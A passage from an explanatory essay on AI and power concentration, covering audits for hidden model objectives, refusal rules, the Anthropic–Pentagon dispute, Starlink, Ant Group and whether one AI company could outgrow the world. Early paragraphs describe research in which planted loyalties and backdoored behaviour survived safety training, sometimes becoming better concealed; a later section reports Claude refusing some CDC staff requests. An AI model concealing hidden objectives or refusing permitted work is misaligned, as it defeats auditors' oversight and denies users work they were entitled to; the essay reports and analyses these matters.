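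Auditors' access to a model probably matters more than their cleverness. In an earlier experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues, four teams looked for a hidden objective in a model. The three teams that could examine its internal workings and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. Forethought accordingly recommends that independent auditors see the model's internals, the training data and the code, together with a record of who changed what. But a chief executive who had planted a loyalty in a model would decide what auditors could see, so the right of access would have to come from law or a government contract.

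### Rules that make models refuse

Developers can also train models to refuse to help with a power grab, as a soldier might. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models that prohibits them from helping anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks them to. Forethought proposes similar rules that would require AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help anyone plant secret loyalties or get around a company's security.

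Such rules are difficult to apply. Lobbying is legal but can be part of a plot, and someone looking for weaknesses in a computer network may intend to repair it or attack it. A conspirator could also divide the work into harmless-looking requests. Forethought therefore wants companies to record how their staff use AI and to review those records for patterns that no single conversation would reveal.

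Lamerton and Roger's experiment also shows why a good record of refusals isn't enough. Their models almost always refused requests about the wrong politician, so a tester who tried several other names would have concluded that the rule was working. In earlier research by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, which Lamerton and Roger cite, hidden behaviour survived safety training. Training against examples of the bad behaviour sometimes taught the model to conceal it better. Refusal rules can stop an outsider, or an executive who has to use the same model as everyone else, but they offer little protection against a person who controls the training.

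Forethought's proposals for military AI rely less on the model's judgement. Several senior officials would have to approve orders to large numbers of autonomous weapons, and armies would develop their systems with AI from more than one company. In effect, these rules set a minimum size for the winning coalition. A president might try to abolish them in an emergency, and Forethought admits that a determined leader could remove many of its safeguards. It still thinks they are worth having, partly because the officials who hold a veto would fight to keep it, and partly because many people who would never plan a coup might take power if they found that nothing would stop them.

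## When governments depend on technology companies

In early 2026 the United States military relied on one AI model, Anthropic's Claude, for its classified work, although Forethought had advised armies to use AI from more than one company. When the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over how the military could use Claude, the Pentagon needed more than seven months to remove it. A supplier that hard to replace has some power over its customer. How close that power comes to governing depends on what the supplier can do with it and how the state can respond.

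### How dependence forms

Governments usually come to depend on a company without choosing to. An agency buys a product that works, connects its records to it, trains staff to use it and rewrites its procedures around it. Other contractors then build products on top of it. Each step makes sense to the people taking it but makes leaving harder. Eventually ministers have to deal with any threat to withdraw the service, because losing it would stop something that the public or the army needs.

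Most of this happened with Claude in about two years. American intelligence and defence agencies began using it in 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records that the Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a top-secret facility clearance, and that in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Any competitor would have needed its own clearances to take over.

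Claude also became part of the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, which the data company Palantir runs. According to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, a Spanish version of a BBC report, analysts sorted satellite images and drone footage in Maven, then passed the data to Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying possible targets. Officials often used the system to write one-page reports for their superiors. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that such tools are "not just plug and play" (*Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, republished by MyJoyOnline).

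Cloud computing, in which companies rent out storage and processing, has the same problem on a larger scale. Britain's competition regulator found in 2025 that fewer than 1 per cent of cloud customers changed provider in a year, though some presumably stayed because they were satisfied.

If the supplier is foreign, its own government may also be able to give it orders. In February 2025 Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had never suspended its services to the court itself. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with an open-source German product.

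Private citizens may soon find it just as hard to leave a supplier. In *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger* (November 2026), Max von Thun argued that personal AI agents are much harder to leave than chatbots. Someone who switches to a new chatbot gets roughly the same answers on the first day. But an agent buys things, sends emails and makes reservations, so it needs access to its user's bank, calendar and inbox. It also gets better as it learns the user's habits. Someone who switches agents has to grant those permissions again and teach the new agent their habits. The large companies also attach their agents to products people already have: Google's Gemini to Android, Meta's Muse to WhatsApp, and Microsoft's Copilot to Office.

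Von Thun directs the European branch of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. He gives no figures for how many people switch, and he grants that the market for agents is still competitive. But the Pentagon's experience fits his argument. The Pentagon found other capable models without much trouble and apparently spent most of the time separating Claude from the software around it. Von Thun wants governments to stop large companies from favouring their own agents, ban invasive surveillance, require agents to act in their users' interests, and make agents interoperable so that people can switch easily. Interoperability would help most if it covered what an agent has learned about its user.

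### Refusing service and giving orders

A supplier can stop a government from doing something by refusing service, but it can't give orders to soldiers or officials. The East India Company could do so in Bengal because it commanded the troops and collected the taxes, and no technology company has comparable powers.

How much a company's refusal hurts depends on who runs the system day to day. SpaceX operates its Starlink satellites itself, so it can grant or deny internet coverage area by area during a battle. Anthropic had far less control over the version of Claude it made for the military. Once a copy was running on government systems, Anthropic could not alter it, shut it down or see what officials typed into it. Its contract banned certain uses, but it had no technical means of enforcing the ban. It could still decline to sign the next contract or supply the next model.

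A company can also train a model to refuse some requests. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its staff's requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to solve the problem, but the incident later counted against Anthropic in court because it showed that a company's choices can still affect a customer after it has lost all access to the product.

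A supplier's power to refuse service comes closest to a power to command when the customer has no substitute, because the supplier can then set conditions for continuing. Ukraine was in that position in 2022. On 26 February, two days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's digital minister asked Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, for its Starlink service. Musk switched it on within hours, and Ukrainian units soon relied on it to communicate and fly drones. In September, SpaceX told the Pentagon that it could not keep paying for the service indefinitely. Around the same time, Ukraine asked Musk to extend coverage to Crimea for a sea drone attack on the Russian fleet. He refused because he feared escalation. The political scientist Ian Bremmer writes in *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question* that even the Pentagon could not change Musk's mind.

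Other accounts differ from this one. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson first wrote that Musk had cut off existing coverage, but later said that there had been none near Crimea and that Musk had declined to provide it. Musk said in 2023 that American sanctions had also prevented him from doing so, and that he would have obeyed an order from President Biden, who never gave one. In 2025 Reuters reported that Musk had ordered engineers to cut coverage in parts of Ukraine, including near Kherson, during the 2022 counter-offensive. SpaceX called that report inaccurate.

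Musk prevailed over Ukraine on Crimea because he owned the only suitable network. But the evidence does not support Bremmer's claim that he single-handedly altered the course of the war. Ukrainian sea drones still attacked the Russian fleet at Sevastopol on 29 October 2022, and Russia later moved many of its ships away. In June 2023 the Pentagon announced that it would pay for Starlink in Ukraine, which contractually obliged SpaceX to provide part of the service.

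The United States would struggle to do without SpaceX. When Trump and Musk quarrelled in June 2025, Trump threatened to cancel the government contracts of Musk's companies, and Musk said SpaceX would retire the spacecraft that carried NASA's astronauts. Either threat, if carried out, would also have badly hurt the side that made it. Musk withdrew his within hours. The Wall Street Journal reported in July that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and concluded that most were too important to end.

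### China's halt of Ant Group's listing

Ant Group ran Alipay, a payment app with about a billion users, and arranged loans for roughly 500 million people. Banks supplied almost all the money for those loans and bore most of the risk, while Ant took fees. On 24 October 2020 its founder, Jack Ma, told a conference in Shanghai that Chinese banks thought like pawnshops and that regulators were holding back innovation. Regulators summoned him on 2 November and published draft rules that would make online lenders fund at least 30 per cent of the loans they made jointly with banks. The next day, two days before trading was due to begin, the Shanghai stock exchange suspended Ant's listing, which would have raised more than $34 billion, the most of any listing in history. The Wall Street Journal reported that Xi Jinping had personally made the decision to suspend it.

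Ant then restructured under the central bank's supervision. In January 2023 Ma gave up control, and his share of the votes fell from just over half to about 6 per cent. That July, regulators fined the group about $1 billion.

The state won in ten days because Ant needed its permission to lend, process payments and sell shares, and because Ma had no independent court to appeal to. Users' dependence on Alipay did not protect him, since the authorities could change who controlled the company and leave the app running. They had a reasonable case about the loans, though the timing suggests that the speech mattered too. The crackdown was expensive for China, as investors sold shares in its technology companies. In February 2025, Xi invited Ma to a televised meeting meant to reassure private business.

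### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions on military customers and allow them "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons by itself, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The Pentagon held that the law already set the limits and that a supplier should not add its own.

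Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him three days to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would exclude Anthropic as a "supply chain risk", or might compel it to provide Claude without limits under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Judge Lin later pointed out that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential. Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with up to six months to phase them out, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any business with the company. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day. On 4 March, a day after Anthropic was formally designated a supply chain risk, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, was still emailing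 Amodei about a contract and wrote that they were "very close".

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that in the Washington case, the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation. The court weighed the financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military buys AI during a war. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

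Anthropic won its case in California on 27 August. The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could access Claude through a back door, and argued instead that it had lost trust in the company. Judge Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had not given the company a proper chance to respond. She said the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

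On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 against Anthropic. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains how two courts could reach opposite results from the same events. The law in the California case covers sabotage by an "adversary", while the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act covers manipulation by "any person". According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable. It thought he could reasonably fear that Claude would refuse a task during an operation, whatever Anthropic intended. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, would have required malicious intent under this law as well.

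The removal fell behind schedule. On 10 September Michael told reporters that the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified work off Claude, including everything on Maven "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The BBC's sources contradicted him, saying that in late September the military was still using Claude for intelligence work and in operations against Iran, and that Claude was embedded in Maven. On 5 October, more than a month after Hegseth's deadline, the Pentagon announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, but it did not explain the delay. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said the change had no effect on operations, though he had an interest in defending his company's product (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

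On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the judges to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The judges had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that they would probably agree to hear it (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). He bases this on a short record of three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. For now, Judge Lin's ruling blocks the wider ban, but the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and contracts.

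The Pentagon removed Claude but never obtained a version without limits. Anthropic kept its two limits but lost the Pentagon as a customer, along with other business that it valued in court at between hundreds of millions and billions of dollars. The Pentagon could leave because OpenAI, Google and xAI had capable models and were willing to supply them. It never had to restore the contract, so Anthropic was not entrenched.

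The result might have been different if Anthropic had been further ahead. Judge Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, began using Anthropic's Mythos model in April, weeks after the ban. Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because that model might have fallen behind its competitors. It would be more dangerous for the Pentagon to rely on a supplier that was far ahead of all its competitors.

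### Palantir's place in government

Palantir kept its position while the models inside Maven changed, so the Pentagon's dependence on the company has not fallen, even though it now depends less on any one model. Sankar said in October that the Pentagon now used models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models, which customers can download and run themselves. Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* reports that he advised institutions to make sure they can change models freely. He has a commercial interest in saying so, because a customer that keeps changing models still needs a platform to run them on.

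Palantir's software joins databases that agencies used to keep apart. In 2023 NHS England awarded a group led by Palantir a seven-year contract worth up to £330 million to connect health service data. In 2025 the US Army combined 75 contracts into one agreement with Palantir worth up to $10 billion over ten years. American immigration officials use Palantir's software to find people to deport.

Keeping records separate limits what any one official can learn about a person. Palantir's software joins them, which gives officials more power over citizens even though the company gives no orders. In February 2023, Germany's Constitutional Court found that laws in Hesse and Hamburg let the police analyse combined data too freely. Hesse rewrote its law but kept Palantir's software, which the police were unwilling to give up.

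The software may also reduce the number of people a government needs. Sankar, whose company supplies it, says that planning 1,000 strikes in a day used to take 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. If this is even roughly right, far fewer officers have a chance to question a target. Bloomberg reported that American staff had relied too heavily on Maven's AI before a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed at least 123 children. Sankar disputed this and thought human error more likely, though he was still waiting for the final report.

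### Technopolar, technofeudal or still run by states

In 2021 Bremmer, who heads the consultancy Eurasia Group, introduced the idea of a "technopolar" world, in which a few technology companies shape world politics alongside states. He then saw companies and governments as rivals and described futures in which one or the other came out ahead. By 2025 he thought the greater danger was that they would merge. He argued that some technology leaders had stopped trying to escape the state and were trying to capture it. His main example was Musk, who spent nearly $300 million helping Trump return to power and then received wide authority over the federal government. Bremmer contrasts this with China, where companies serve the Communist Party, but he expects the American and Chinese systems to become more alike because neither puts democracy first.

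Later events contradict part of this argument. Musk left the government at the end of May 2025 and was quarrelling with Trump within days. The following year, the same administration tried to remove Anthropic from every federal agency. This looks more like a president rewarding some companies and punishing others than like a merger. Bremmer's warning about data is harder to dismiss. He cites reports that officials were combining tax, immigration, health and Social Security records, though he is guessing when he suggests that Musk's xAI might be training on them.

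In *Technofeudalism* (2023), Yanis Varoufakis, an economist and former Greek finance minister, claims that a new form of feudalism has already replaced capitalism. He regards Amazon as an estate rather than a market. Its owner decides which sellers a buyer sees and takes a share of each sale, much as a lord took a share of the harvest. Varoufakis calls this share "cloud rent" and uses the term "cloud serfs" for users whose unpaid activity makes the platform valuable. The commissions that von Thun expects dominant agents to charge would also be cloud rent.

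The comparison with feudalism has some merit as a description of how platforms make money, but it is a poor guide to who governs. A feudal lord often judged disputes on his land and raised soldiers from it. Amazon does not have that kind of authority over its sellers. They are severely dependent on the company, and many would lose most of their customers if they left, but they can leave, and they can take Amazon to a court it does not run.

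In 2021 Stephen Walt, a scholar of international relations at Harvard, responded to Bremmer's original essay by predicting that big technology companies would not remake the global order. People who share his view point out that every data centre and every executive is on some state's territory, and that state can tax, seize or arrest them. Ant's defeat is strong evidence for this view. The Anthropic dispute also supports it, since the company's only defence was to sue the government in the government's own courts.

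Ukraine relied on Starlink, but even with an army, laws and a seat at the United Nations, it could not arrest Elon Musk or seize his satellites. Only the United States could have compelled him to act. States hold decisive power through force, law and control of territory, but a company usually has to fear only the states where it keeps its people and equipment. Most governments have no leading AI company in their territory, so they would be in Ukraine's position if one of those companies refused to serve them.

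### The legal levers now in force

Governments without such companies can still control access to their markets, and the European Union has the strongest power to do so. The table compares this power with the main American measures.

| Measure | In effect | What it allows or requires | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, enforcement against general-purpose models | Since 2 August 2026 | The European Commission can restrict a model's sale, have it withdrawn, or fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Exempts military, defence and national security uses |
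| California's SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | Large developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents | Fines of at most $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Similar duties, with 72 hours to report an incident | Not yet in force |
| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026 | Six companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Voluntary and legally unenforceable |
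| US Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act | Used against Anthropic since March 2026 | The Pentagon can exclude a supplier from its contracts | Anthropic's request for a rehearing is pending |

The European Commission's power to order a model's withdrawal is hard to use once people rely on the model. European firms and hospitals would lose access to it, and the American government might retaliate. Companies can also choose to withhold models from the EU, as Meta did with some of its new ones in 2024 because it considered the rules unpredictable.

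The American state laws are weakest on audits. California requires large developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but not to hire any. The law applies in full only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so the highest fine for a violation is at most 0.2 per cent of revenue. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

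The White House accord provides for outside auditors, but nobody can enforce it. Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). Anthropic signed four days after losing in the D.C. Circuit and six days before the Pentagon announced that it had dropped Claude. Trump met Amodei twice that week and praised him in front of reporters, though in February he had called Anthropic's leaders "Leftwing nut jobs". A company whose treatment depends this much on one man's opinion has good reason to please him.

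### When the state wins

One democratic argument for siding with the Pentagon is that voters can remove a president but not Amodei. Joel Thayer (2026) made a version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a company whose product is critical to military operations should not keep control over lawful uses of it. Someone who disliked Musk's decision about Crimea should find this hard to reject, since both cases involve an executive limiting what an army can do.

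However, the power the Pentagon won reaches well beyond that principle. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, asks whether a logistics company would now count as a risk if it refused to send staff into a war zone without enough protection, or a cloud provider if it threatened to cut off a customer that did not pay. Anthropic complains in its petition of "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Both have an interest in the matter, since Anthropic is arguing its own case and the firm advises contractors, but the majority did hold that Hegseth needed no evidence of bad intent.

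The two uses that Anthropic refused to allow also matter for the danger of a coup, because someone who wanted to rule without the consent of soldiers and officials would need a way to watch opponents and weapons that work without soldiers who might refuse orders. Companies can make this harder by writing limits into their contracts or training them into their models, but a government that can punish companies for such limits can get them removed. If the contract allows every lawful use, the only remaining limit is the law, and the executive branch is usually the first to decide what the law permits.

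The obstacle was never large, since three competitors were ready to replace Anthropic. Having several suppliers protects a government from any one company's veto, but it also makes one company's scruples nearly useless as a check on the government. Limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons would therefore have to come from a law that binds the government whichever company wins the contract. Congress could pass such a law, but the courts would have to be willing to enforce it in wartime, and the D.C. Circuit's majority was reluctant to second-guess the Pentagon while the country was fighting.

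China has no such check on the state. When the party took control of Ant, power passed from an unelected billionaire to unelected officials. American companies can still sue, and Anthropic has won once. But the D.C. Circuit's majority found that the Pentagon had skipped the notice and hearing legally required before an exclusion, and treated this as a harmless error. If the full court agrees, a future president could exclude a supplier first and hear its defence afterwards.

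## Whether one company could outgrow its rivals and the state

The Pentagon could drop Claude because OpenAI, Google and xAI had capable models to replace it. A company whose rivals had fallen far behind would be much harder to replace. If it also came to produce more than the rest of the world combined, governments might have no way to make it obey. It could gain this power without a coup, and perhaps without breaking the law.

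### How a small lead could grow

AI developers still rely on human researchers to improve their models. Once models can do this research themselves, the leading developer could run thousands of copies of its best model to design a better one, which would then do the research faster. A rival three months behind would go through the same stages, but as progress sped up, a three-month gap would mean a larger difference in ability. The leader could sell work that nobody else could match and spend the profits on chips, robots and power stations. Eventually, the courts and regulators meant to restrain the company would have far fewer resources than it had, and might need its AI to do their own work.

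Tom Davidson's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) is mainly about countries, with a short appendix on companies, and he calls it speculative. Under ordinary exponential growth, an economy eight times the size of another stays eight times the size as long as both grow at the same rate. Davidson thinks AGI could make growth "superexponential", meaning that the growth rate keeps rising. An economy could turn its output into more AI workers and robots, which would produce more output. He acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

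His charts use the equation Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is an economy's starting size and k is the same constant for every economy. Suppose two economies start at sizes 2 and 1. When the larger has doubled to 4, the smaller has reached only 1.33, so the twofold gap has become threefold. When the larger reaches 8, the smaller is at 1.6 and the gap is fivefold. The equation gives infinite output on a particular date, so it can only describe growth for a limited period.

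### Seven years to half the world's output

A company does not need superexponential growth to overtake everyone else. It only needs to keep growing faster than they do. Suppose it starts with a share s of world output and grows at a continuous rate g₁, while the rest of the world grows at g₂. The ratio of its output to everyone else's starts at s/(1 − s) and grows at the rate g₁ − g₂. The company has half of world output when that ratio reaches one, which takes

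t = ln((1 − s)/s) / (g₁ − g₂) years.

A company with 1 per cent of world output that doubled in size every year, while the rest of the world economy grew by 3 per cent a year, would account for half of world output in about seven years and 90 per cent a little over three years after that. The ratio of the rest of the world's output to the company's, (1 − s)/s, starts at 99, and its natural logarithm is about 4.6. The continuous growth rates are 0.69 for the company and about 0.03 for the rest of the world, and dividing 4.6 by the difference, 0.66, gives the seven years.

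No company is that large today. Amazon's sales in 2025 were about $717 billion, or roughly 0.6 per cent of world output, and this overstates its share because sales include the cost of goods that Amazon bought from others. Specialist AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic each sold less than $100 billion that year, which is under 0.1 per cent of world output. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites data showing that AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year. A company that started with 0.1 per cent of world output and kept tripling would reach half in about six and a half years. That is mostly a reason to distrust the extrapolation, since small companies often triple their sales and giant ones do not. Investors have also paid for most of the AI companies' spending, and they could not do so for a company approaching the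 size of the world economy.

The growth rates matter more than the starting share. The table shows the effect of changing each rate separately for the company that starts with 1 per cent. The numbers are illustrations, not forecasts.

| What changes | Leader's growth | Growth elsewhere | Years to half of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Doubles every year | 3% a year | 6.9 |
| A tax takes 30% of what the leader would have reinvested | 62% a year | 3% a year | 10.1 |
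| Trade with the leader makes its customers richer | Doubles every year | 15% a year | 8.3 |
| Rivals copy the leader's technology | Doubles every year | 50% a year | 16.0 |
| Factories and power stations take time to build | Doubles every three years | 3% a year | 22.8 |
| The same tax and trade, with the leader doubling every two years | 27% a year | 15% a year | 45 |

### Trade, copying and factories

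Trade helps the leader's customers as well as the leader. Davidson points out that the United States, with about a quarter of world output, could not outgrow everyone else if the other three-quarters traded among themselves, because theirs would be the larger economy. A country or bloc would need more than half of world output before it could outgrow the others by cutting them off. He thinks the United States might reach that share, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. Cutting off trade would still be expensive, because no country can make advanced chips alone. In one of his examples, output temporarily falls to a third of its previous level. A company would be hurt more than a country, because it makes far fewer of the things it needs.

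Davidson thinks the strongest objection is that rivals could copy the leader's technology. OpenAI announced its o1 model with a chart showing how performance improved with more computing power, and he thinks the chart alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. Rivals can train their own models on the answers of any model that is for sale, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart. Selling AI abroad also helps industry grow there. If workers in a German factory use an American model to learn how to build better robots, the robots and the skill to make them end up in Germany. The leader could refuse to sell, but it would give up most of its revenue.

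A reader who replied to the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thought Davidson had overestimated copying, because once AI systems do all the research, no employee knows the secrets, so nobody can leak them or take them to a competitor. This is a reasonable point about a laboratory's research methods if the AI systems are secure. It applies less to products, which the company has to release. Forethought's appendix notes that a company has an advantage over a country here because it can coordinate its own sales, whereas a government would have to stop many competing businesses from selling abroad.

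A company's largest obstacle is acquiring physical equipment. In Davidson's scenario, the company first gains a monopoly on the most advanced AI, perhaps by automating research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's AI chips, by lobbying for favourable rules, or by sabotaging its rivals. It would then control nearly all of the world's useful thinking but own hardly any factories. Davidson puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion, so even a company that spent $1 trillion a year could not buy half of it.

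It would therefore need equipment that builds more equipment. Davidson supposed that the company acquires $1 trillion of it and has nine months before a rival catches up. If the equipment doubled every month, it would be worth $512 trillion by then. But he estimated that soon after AGI arrived, such equipment would take about a year to double. At that rate, the same growth would take about nine years, much longer than any AI developer could expect to keep a monopoly. He later added that the company might have much better AI by the time it began to build, which would make faster doubling more plausible. He concluded that a company could "plausibly" outgrow the world, but only if governments did not intervene, and that it probably would not.

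Governments would have time to notice and good reason to intervene, because a company with that much industry could make weapons. Mines, factories and power stations stand on land that some state controls, and soldiers can occupy them. The East India Company outgrew the Indian states around it because it used its revenue to raise armies. A company that owned half of the world's factories but had no army would still depend on the states where they stood for protection. But it could become hard to constrain well before it owned that much, if a government relied on it for much of its tax revenue and for the AI that ran its ministries.

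### How long a lead lasts

If leads in AI were already widening, the same company should stay in front for longer and longer. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 tests of AI models into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between then and June 2026, 17 other models took the lead, each for less than 100 days and for a median of about seven weeks.

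But Epoch measures how long each model leads, and a company can lead for longer than any one of its models if it replaces its own model at the top. OpenAI's o1-mini took the lead in September 2024 and kept it for 96 days, and OpenAI's o1 then led for another 98, so the company led for more than six months. Five of the six longest leads belonged to OpenAI models. When Claude Fable 5 took first place in June 2026, ProPakistani reported that it was the first Anthropic model to do so since Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. It beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by one point, well within the index's margin of error.

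Public votes show an even closer race. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives ratings from a website where people compare two anonymous answers and choose the better one. In March 2026 Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. The 22-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI means that people would prefer Anthropic's answer about 53 per cent of the time. In *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, the economist Brad DeLong concludes that models are becoming interchangeable and that the power to charge high prices will pass to businesses that adapt them to particular organisations. If he is right, the best model would not earn enough to buy the world's factories. However, the argument that one company could outgrow the rest depends on its model's skill at AI research, and votes on short answers are a poor guide to that.

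Open-weight models are further behind. Epoch AI compared the best open and closed models on every day from January to late May 2026 and found that the open ones lagged by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. Epoch counted an open model as having caught up unless the closed one was clearly better. Under a stricter test, the lag was six months. In October 2025, Epoch had found an average lag of three months for the period since January 2023. Stanford HAI also found that the gap had grown, from 0.5 per cent in August 2024 to 3.3 per cent in March 2026.

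A four-month lead would normally be too short for a company to build a new industry, let alone outgrow the world. But the company could achieve much more in that time if research accelerated. Epoch also gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their makers concentrate on the public ones, and the leading companies do not always release their best models.

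The market for computing is much more concentrated than the market for models. Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, and Google and Amazon design most of the rest. TSMC, a Taiwanese company with about 70 per cent of the contract chipmaking market in 2025, manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. In cloud computing, Synergy Research put Amazon's share at 29 per cent in late 2025, Microsoft's at 20 and Google's at 13. An AI developer that wanted to outgrow the world would have to buy from these companies or replace them, and they would have little reason to sell everything to one customer that might later do without them. This makes it harder for one developer to dominate, but a few suppliers could also decide which developers get to compete.

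### Whether AI research is speeding itself up

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its own research and development Claude carries out. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that the index uses a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" a task if it can do most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. In more than 90 per cent of cases it did at least large parts of the work. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked without people.

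Anthropic drew all of these figures from internal work records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. They measure who does the work, not how fast it goes. Claude could lead a quarter of the tasks and hardly change the pace if the slow part was waiting for experiments to finish. Anthropic also reported finding no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. In *When AI builds itself*, it wrote "We are not there yet" about an AI that designs its own successor.

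Outsiders have had trouble checking such statements. METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, reviewed Anthropic's February account of the risks of automated research and found that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR criticised the survey's size and questions. METR also objected that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, complains more broadly in *When AI Builds AI* that nearly all the evidence on this subject comes from "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

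Cunningham and colleagues calculated how much help with research AI would have to provide for progress to keep accelerating without more researchers or computing power. In their model, more research effort produces more efficient algorithms, which produce more capable AI, which adds to research effort. The strength of this loop is the product of the strengths of its three links. Progress accelerates if the product is greater than one and gradually slows if it is less.

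In recent years, research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have each roughly tripled every year, so Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling one doubles the other. Epoch's data suggest that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's ECI score. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points would have to double research productivity, a gain of about 15 per cent per point.

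The best estimate of AI's current contribution is lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave programmers little or no measurable benefit. Since then, Anthropic's staff have said in a survey that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, whereas 15 per cent a point would require a gain of more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think that even fourfold is very likely an overestimate.

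An average over 16 points can hide a recent change, though. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have added 19 per cent, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect is growing and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. They cite OpenAI's statement that it increased the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding a hundredfold in six months. They had almost no direct evidence for the most important link, from better AI to more research, so the estimate of 9 per cent could be far off.

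Even a loop that passed the threshold might not stay above it. AI researchers need computing power for experiments, and the easiest improvements to algorithms may run out. Better models may also need new data. Local opposition can also limit the supply of computing power. Americans forced the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

The acceleration could also be narrow. AI might improve very quickly at programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and much more slowly at running a factory or negotiating with a supplier. A company could then have a huge lead on research tests and still be unable to turn it into output. Even so, Cunningham and colleagues warn that small differences in technical skill between companies could become large differences in power, and a company with unmatched ability in software could be dangerous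 through hacking alone.

### Who gets the strongest models

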